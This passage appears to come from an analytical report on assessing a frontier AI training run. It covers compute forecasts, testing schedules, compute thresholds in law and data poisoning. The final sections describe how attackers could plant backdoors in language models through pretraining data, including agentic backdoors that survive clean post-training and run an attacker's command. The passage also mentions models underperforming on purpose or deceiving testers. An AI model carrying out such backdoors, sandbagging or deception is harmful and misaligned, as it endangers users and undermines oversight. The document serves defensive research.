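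Earlier estimates of the yearly efficiency gain were lower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a threefold yearly gain. At that rate, the ability would still need 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a year, more than the example run has. Whether the red team should expect the ability therefore depends on which estimate it uses.

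The pace may also have changed since then. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. METR estimated overall progress, not training efficiency. But if efficiency gains also doubled in pace, the sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, and the ability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 2.8 × 10²⁴ a year later.

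A red team can combine these figures into a forecast for the example. Suppose the developer trained its last model a year earlier with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using four times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units, and a year of better methods adds 0.30. The total of 0.53 is close to the increase from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and by Ho and colleagues' conversion it corresponds to a time horizon about seven times longer.

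This forecast is more robust than the separate estimates of what compute and algorithms contribute. Using any one of the three Llama generations instead of the average gives a total between 0.54 and 0.57, because the method divides an observed rate of progress between compute and algorithms, so an error in one largely cancels an error in the other. The errors cancel only if the plan has compute growing about four- or fivefold a year, as it has in the past. They wouldn't cancel in a forecast of what a rival could do next year with a tenth of the budget.

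### What post-training and inference add

Inference compute is the compute a model uses when it runs, for example to reason at length before answering. The training budget doesn't include it, but the index can give a rough idea of how much inference compute and post-training add to capability. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o at 1.77 and o3, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.51. The two models have almost the same pretraining loss, so most of the 0.74 difference presumably came from post-training and inference compute. With k at 0.168, getting the same gain from training compute alone would take about 80 times as much. It would take about 480 times as much at the lowest value of k and about 40 times as much at the highest.

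This conversion is crude because the values of k come from older models, but even its lower end is ten times the fourfold increase in the example's budget. Scaffolding also affects the forecast. Apollo Research expected a model with a basic scaffold to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified in January 2028, 22 months later than one with an optimised scaffold. A forecast for the example should therefore state the planned reinforcement learning, the reasoning budget per task and the tools the model will have.

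### When to test during training

Forecasts this uncertain are more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether it is safe. Anthropic's early safety policy called for new evaluations after each fourfold increase in effective compute. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a fourfold increase corresponds to about 0.23 units, or five months of progress at the frontier.

The rule is less precise than it sounds because its test points depend on the assumed gain in efficiency. The table applies the rule to the example run, with the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model from a year earlier as the last one tested.

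| Assumed efficiency gain over the year | Effective compute compared with the last model | Fourfold test points, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 times | 33% |
| 6-fold | 24 times | 17% and 67% |
| 9-fold | 36 times | 11% and 44% |
| 36-fold | 144 times | 3%, 11% and 44% |

A cautious team would use the earlier points and always test again at the end. The ninefold row is another estimate by Ho and colleagues. It tracks the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable models.

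Later practice relies less on compute alone. According to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic tracked a capability index based on Ho and colleagues' method when evaluating its model Claude Mythos Preview. The index captures gains from post-training, but only once there is a model to test. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers still use a FLOP cut-off before training to decide which runs can skip a full assessment, with exceptions for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. They also consider algorithmic improvements and whether the model is meant to be a major launch. During training, they may watch loss and benchmark scores for departures from the usual pattern. An unexpectedly low score also deserves investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

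The model keeps training while tests run. Automated benchmarks take days, but the Frontier Model Forum says checking whether a model has specific dangerous skills can take a couple of weeks. In the example, the checkpoint at 17% arrives on about day 6. If the results arrive two weeks later and training has not paused, the model will have had 3.4 times as much compute as the version the team tested, which is nearly a full fourfold interval.

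The safety margin has to cover this delay, the growth until the next test and any improvement in how people use the model after release. A fourfold margin is far too small if the team tests a checkpoint that has had no reasoning training, since the step from GPT-4o to o3 was equivalent to a roughly 80-fold increase. Before deciding how close the model is to a capability threshold, the team should give each checkpoint a short version of the planned post-training, good tools and a generous reasoning budget. For abilities that could do harm inside the company, such as acting autonomously or deceiving testers, the team cannot wait until just before release to do this.

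## Compute thresholds in law

Forecasts of dangerous ability are too uncertain to write into a statute, so legislators have mostly regulated by training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. The European Union's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York use 10²⁶. At 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the example run would give its developer extensive duties in the EU and none under the California or New York thresholds.

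### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Threshold, FLOP | Main duties | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | 240 times the threshold |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2.4 times the threshold |
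| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A transparency report at release, and a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | 24% of the threshold |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with revenue above $500 million | Safety frameworks and incident reports | 24% of the threshold |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notice of planned training, security measures, red team results | 24% of the general threshold |

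The European Commission's guidelines set the lower European threshold. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), the guidelines treat a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The duty to publish a summary of the training data therefore applies to many developers whose models are far from the frontier.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is about as capable as the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. Companies reserve chips for a large run months ahead, so they usually know before training starts that a model will meet the threshold.

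In the example, even if the real total were 30% below the estimate, the run would still use about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two weeks should begin when the developer approves the plan. If the developer waited until its chips had performed 10²⁵ operations, on about day 15, the notice could arrive as late as day 29 of a 35-day run.

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or "initiated the training of" one, as quoted in the National Law Review. A company can therefore become a "frontier developer" before it has a finished model. But the law doesn't require notice of a planned run, and a transparency report is due only when the developer deploys the model.

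Developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis by the California State Assembly defines these as risks that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the analysis, the bill sets no particular standards but requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent.

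The example would stay outside SB 53 even after much more fine-tuning. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take another 63 trillion tokens, about three times the original token count.

New York's RAISE Act, in the amended version signed on March 27, 2026, uses the same compute and revenue figures. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, traces the New York and Illinois frameworks to California's. Their definitions may still differ, so the example's developer should check the Illinois statute separately.

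The 10²⁶ figure appeared earlier in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about current and planned training runs above that level. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their red teams had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order had a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. It also required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The 20,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of 2 × 10¹⁹, a fifth of that threshold, so the order would not have required a report on either the run or the cluster.

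### Why regulators start with compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for these thresholds. They argue that compute should decide which models regulators examine, and that other evidence, such as capability tests, should usually decide which safeguards each model needs. Precautionary safeguards can also depend on compute, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

Supporters defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can easily calculate its training compute and estimate it before the run. A cloud provider can check how much computation a customer used without learning the details of the model. Because large runs are expensive, a threshold also exempts most small companies and academic groups.

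Rijo reports that by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, from only 12 developers. The largest K2-Horizon model, from a well-equipped university institute, needed about a fifth of the threshold for pretraining. The number of models above the threshold has probably grown since, because frontier training compute grows about fourfold a year according to Heim and Koessler, but the threshold still leaves out most organisations that build AI.

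Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. This argument is less convincing, because they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, even though post-training added little to total compute when they wrote. At the top of that range, a developer with good post-training could use just under 10²⁵ FLOP to make a model that performs like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, without concealing any computation.

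They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, since some large models may be harmless and some small ones, especially specialised models, are dangerous. The researcher Sara Hooker warned in 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They reply that better algorithms might weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

### How the 10²⁶ threshold has aged

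A fixed threshold can become outdated in two opposite ways. As budgets grow, more models cross it, so the law covers companies its drafters never meant to include. Orrick gives this "scope creep" as one reason California reviews its definitions annually. Better methods can also let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* predicts that a static threshold will miss such models while still covering older, less efficient ones.

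Evidence from Anthropic supports the second prediction. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models. As an example, he said that relying on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

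Under California's SB 53, a company that has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP remains a frontier developer, but it must publish transparency reports only for models above that threshold. A new model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP wouldn't require one, however capable it was. In the backslashN discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not. If he is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic but doesn't require transparency reports for several of its leading models.

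Estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that this was predictable. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, 14 months before Anthropic's disclosure. Reason Foundation cites a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, matching a 10²⁶ FLOP model from September 2025 would take about 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. A threefold yearly gain would reduce the requirement to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the example run uses. The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated would reduce it to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what the example run uses.

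These estimates are rough, but they make Heim and Koessler's hope for a gradual change look optimistic. At the sixfold rate, a threshold that is right in January is six times too high a year later. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

backslashN called the disclosure bad news for most proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. The example's cluster, running at 40% utilisation, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days, so an agreement that monitored only much larger clusters could miss a project capable of producing a frontier model.

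Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successor would take more. His reply is reasonable, but each further improvement in methods lowers the requirement, so the problem is only delayed.

Anthropic's figures are consistent with compute still mattering. McCandlish still considers it an important foundation for AI research, and the company's strongest models may well be the ones that used the most. Other developers keep their totals secret, but McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, their comparable models may exceed 10²⁶. Even so, a threshold meant to identify frontier models is seriously flawed if it misses several from a leading developer.

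### The 2026 dispute over 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large AI developers' models, according to IT之家. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company also published a policy framework in June that would let governments block risky models.

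In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill classified models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded the next day in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

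Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. He argued that compliance costs would be harder for small firms to absorb than for large laboratories, which could gain a competitive advantage. He also noted that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

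Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that some models that advanced the frontier had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. Even if Fable 5.0 took the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Nesov supposes, that would be only 30 times the threshold. The 10²⁷ figure used in the comparison may fit the very largest projects, but it is a poor guide to how much compute a highly capable model needs.

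Sacks has a better argument about cost. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on chips like those in the example. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $14 million to $21 million. A well-funded startup can afford this, and more companies will be able to as chips improve. Heim and Koessler themselves list the growing burden on smaller developers as a reason to raise a threshold over time.

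But the same improvements in methods would also make the startup's model more capable. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now would match one trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The disagreement is partly about whether the law should cover companies near the frontier or models that reach a given level of ability. If the concern is that a model could help someone build a weapon, a startup's model doesn't become safe because a larger company has a better one. However, society may have adapted to that level of ability by then, which would be a legitimate reason to regulate it less.

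The proposal's burden on small firms also depends on which companies count as large developers and what those companies must do. McCandlish expects a 10²⁵ threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because it would cover more Claude models. If the law exempted companies with little revenue, many of the startups Sacks worries about could avoid the most expensive requirements.

Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the draft as too weak. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than a rival, the FRONTIER Act, and might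 make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthropic then agreed to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Lowering the threshold would put more models under the law without strengthening the law's powers.

### Alternatives to a single compute threshold

Revenue thresholds address the cost to small firms most directly. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, an amendment added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening startups. The final law sets it at $500 million. A company usually knows its revenue before it starts training, and tax or financial records can confirm it.

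Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A new company with wealthy investors and no customers could train a 10²⁷ FLOP model in California without having to publish a safety framework. A test based on spending would cover that company. It could also include experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which a count of one training run may leave out. But spending would be harder for outsiders to verify than revenue, and the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps changing.

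A domain-specific threshold, such as the one Executive Order 14110 set for biology, is useful where small models could be dangerous. However, it is hard to decide which models belong to the domain. If 1% of the example's corpus were biological sequences, the run would use about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to learn from them, more than twice the order's biological threshold. That threshold would still not have applied, because the corpus was mostly ordinary text. A red team should therefore calculate the compute used on each sensitive subject as well as the total.

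Capability tests measure danger more directly, but a developer needs a model to run them. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model has the same drawback. It covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged by common benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. It adjusts automatically as models improve, but a developer can't apply it with confidence before training, and whether a model qualifies depends partly on what competitors have released.

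Effective compute would account for better methods, and regulators could use it before training, but they would have to choose an efficiency estimate. The full range in Ho and colleagues' work, from no yearly saving to a 50-fold one, is too wide for a legal definition. Regulators could also use pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

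Combining tests is more promising because regulators can use each one for the purpose it suits. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, or with user numbers to find the most widely used. European law already combines measures to some extent. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, including its abilities and number of users.

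A new law could sensibly set a low compute threshold for notice, then use capability tests to determine the more expensive duties. The example's developer could give notice using little more than the 6ND calculation. If the tests found no serious dangers, the developer would avoid most of the costs that worry Sacks. If they found some, the more expensive duties would apply even though the model had used less than a quarter of the compute in California's current threshold.

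Any compute threshold in such a system would still need regular updates. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists criteria for the state's technology department to consider when it reviews the definitions. These criteria favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. Compute meets them better than capability tests do, but they don't require the threshold to stay at 10²⁶.

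The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives a June 1, 2026 deadline for public comments, which was too early for them to draw on Anthropic's December disclosure. The department can only advise the Legislature and can't change the threshold itself. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warns that state agencies may lack the knowledge or staff to update definitions well, and recommends fixed review dates, clear procedures and a competent agency with adequate resources.

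The choice of threshold will matter more if the duties become stricter. In November 2026 the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards use SB 53's current definition, a model below 10²⁶ FLOP could be exempt from them as well as from the transparency report.

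## How poisoned data gets into a model and how little is needed

Tampering with the corpus doesn't change a run's compute total, so a red team has to study tampering separately. The team needs to know who could place material in the training data, what that material could do, and how much of it an attacker would need. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the amount can be very small, although they used models far smaller than the 200-billion-parameter model in the example.

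### Who could poison a corpus

Anyone who publishes on the web can try to get poisoned data into a pretraining corpus. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the curator has checked it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could have used this weakness to poison 0.01% of either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. The researchers assumed an attacker with little skill or money and no inside knowledge. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they examined, and six adopted integrity checks. At that time, the researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

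Integrity checks don't help if the poison was on the page from the start. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that outsiders post in public comments on web pages would reach a final corpus. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages rather than live websites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the added ones, and an open-source filtering pipeline let through 5.5% of the affected pages. Multiplying these rates implies that about 0.13% of all crawled pages would carry added text into the corpus. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus whose filters they used. Other developers' filters may remove more or less.

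Data vendors and contractors have more direct access. A vendor could alter any document it sells, and contractors often supply the examples for post-training. An insider could change the corpus after the filters have run, so the filters would not catch the change. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also mentions a misaligned AI as a possible attacker. Other models generated much of the K2-Horizon training data, which makes this more plausible.

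### What an attacker could achieve

The crudest attack makes the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

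Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the loss changes smoothly as poison enters the data, a should be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers.

Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information and training limits the influence of any one example. Raising the limit preserves more of that information but also gives the poison more influence. Balancing these effects produces exponents below 2, so small doses do more harm than the smooth theory predicts.

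*C* and *a* both rose with model size. A larger *C* means more damage at a given share of poison, but a larger *a* means the damage shrinks faster as poison becomes rarer. The result therefore doesn't show that large models are more sensitive to trace amounts of poison.

A developer would probably notice a general loss of quality in its benchmark scores. A changed disposition (a tendency that appears in many situations) is less obvious. Graf and colleagues poisoned small models to favour one company over a competitor. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, a pretrained model of 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the rate was 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one, so most of the bias had gone.

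A backdoor, hidden until its trigger appears, is harder still to notice. It has also received the most careful study.

### Why the number of documents matters more than the percentage

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

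The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with an increase above 200, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Souly and colleagues therefore reject measuring the poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the data. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%. In the example run, that would be 20 billion tokens, which makes an attack look impractical because the corpus is so large. But if 250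 documents are enough at any size, the poison would make up only about one in 48 million of the run's tokens, and a larger corpus would help the attacker by offering more places to put the documents.

The same pattern appeared in other settings. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. The poison planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, and its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

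A likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the response. Larger models also learn more from each example, which helps offset the extra clean data. Still, the German backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers stopped adding poison and trained Pythia on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

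### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that test with a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. All the post-training data was clean, including the data for safety training and reinforcement learning.

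The table gives the results after post-training, averaged over three training runs. The brackets show the lowest and highest run.

| Model size | At least one success in 32 tries | Success in a single try | At least one success in 32 tries, with a different trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% |

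Counting 32 tries is reasonable because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. However, the chance of success at each encounter was about half, not 92.7%. The result depended heavily on the attacker's choices. At 4 billion parameters, the rate fell to 10.5% with a different trigger and to 3.2% with another style of poison document. The 1.7-billion-parameter runs ranged from 24% to 84%, so the increase with size is more certain than the individual figures.

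The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. A developer who looked only at ordinary test scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

Testing the pretrained model for the backdoor could also have been misleading. After pretraining, the 1.7-billion-parameter models ran the malicious command on only 2.9% of prompts in 32 tries. Clean fine-tuning raised this to 55.9%, because it taught the models the format in which an agent receives requests and acts. Preference training left the rate almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly. A red team should therefore give a checkpoint some post-training before looking for backdoors, as it should before measuring dangerous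 abilities.

### What the results imply about larger models

Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference to an attack's success, while Hu and colleagues found that it made a large difference. The results are compatible because the experiments scaled the data differently. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, which diluted the poisoned data and could have cancelled out those models' ability to learn from fewer examples. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so larger models had no extra dilution. Neither result is evidence that a developer can rely on model size for protection.

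It's less clear how much poison the more dangerous backdoor would need in a larger corpus. All three model sizes were trained on the same number of poisoned documents, about 500,000, and the same percentage, so the experiment can't show whether the number or the percentage mattered. In the example run, 0.1% of the corpus would be 20 billion tokens, while about 500,000 documents would contain only about 100 million tokens, or 0.0005%.

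Hu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with less poison, using the weaker trigger. At 0.1% poison, the run they used for comparison succeeded on 20.0% of prompts within 32 tries. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate fell to 1.4%. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than were in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. This comparison rests on single runs, but it suggests that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. A backdoor that triggers a harmful action and has to survive post-training seems to need much more poison.

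Other studies found conflicting effects of model size. Bowen and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned fine-tuning data. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the biases planted in pretraining. After clean fine-tuning, their 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Clean fine-tuning may erase a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data.

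The ratio of data to model size could also matter. The smallest model that Hu and colleagues trained processed about 167 tokens per parameter, and the largest only 25. The example run has 100 tokens per parameter. Its size suggests it would be more vulnerable, but its relatively large amount of clean text might offset some of that.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data can make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poison had almost no effect until they added clean examples of the same kind. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples generated by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The examples contained no German, but a model can pass on a habit through apparently unrelated text. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers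 mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the trigger was present, and never without it.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the poison alone for as many steps produced no German, and twenty times as much poison produced at most 4.0%. The table shows how often the trained models displayed the planted behaviour when the trigger was present.

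| Planted behaviour | Poison alone | Poison with matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German (Qwen3-8B) | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers (Qwen3-8B) | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading other digits as 7 (small image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment result is the most relevant to safety but also the weakest. The original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time with the same trigger, so the poison alone added little. The total number of examples stayed the same in this experiment, and the rate of misaligned answers was highest when about a fifth to a quarter of them were poisoned.

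Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both a task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger, so the model being trained can learn to link the new behaviour to either. The part linked to the task is x, and the part linked to the trigger is y. The poisoned examples push x + y towards 1. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, so they push x towards 0. Training also tends to keep the model close to its original state, which pulls both x and y towards 0. This pull is much stronger on y, because the trigger is a small part of the input and needs a larger change in the model to have the same effect.

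Training then amounts to minimising

n_p(1 − x − y)² + (a + q·n_c)x² + c·y²

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, when the clean task is unrelated to the poisoned one, to 1, when it is identical. The constants a and c are the strengths of the pull on x and y, with c much larger than a. Solving for y gives the strength of the behaviour when the trigger appears in a different task:

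L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. The model associates the behavior with the task rather than the trigger, so the trigger has almost no effect outside that task. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Clean data cannot remove the limit set by the term c/n_p, so with 100 poisoned examples L could never exceed about 6%. In the real experiment, Qwen3-8B began to learn the German habit from about 500 poisoned examples when 100,000 clean ones were present.

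The formula captures the main pattern, but some results don't fit it. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit without any clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned examples. Unrelated data didn't always have the predicted effect either. A general instruction dataset produced no German answers when it replaced all the matching clean data, but in the misalignment experiment it raised the rate from 6.7% to 9.7%.

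These results show that it is risky to declare a suspicious batch of data safe after training a small model on that batch alone. They don't necessarily mean the pretraining attacks are worse than reported. Souly, Hu and their colleagues always mixed the poison with a large amount of ordinary text, so their figures already include any strengthening from that text.

### What remains untested at frontier scale

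The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the example's compute. The largest from Hu and colleagues used a ten-thousandth of the example's compute. Anthropic, which took part in the 2025 study, cautioned in a statement quoted by InfoQ (2025) that the number of poisoned documents needed might not stay constant for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that making a model produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

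Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. This is a sensible assumption for planning, but it extrapolates from three model sizes. Their backdoor produced a fixed command, and nobody knows whether poisoned pretraining data could as durably teach an agent to adapt an attack to the system it finds, or to insert subtle flaws into whatever software it is writing.

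Post-training at a large developer is also much more extensive. The reinforcement learning in this experiment used only 200 training tasks, whereas a frontier developer may spend a fifth of its compute on that stage. The additional training might erase a backdoor or make the model better at carrying it out. Many developers, including the K2 Team, also have a stage between pretraining and post-training in which they train on carefully chosen data, and its effect on poison is unknown. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and their language models had at most 8 billion parameters.

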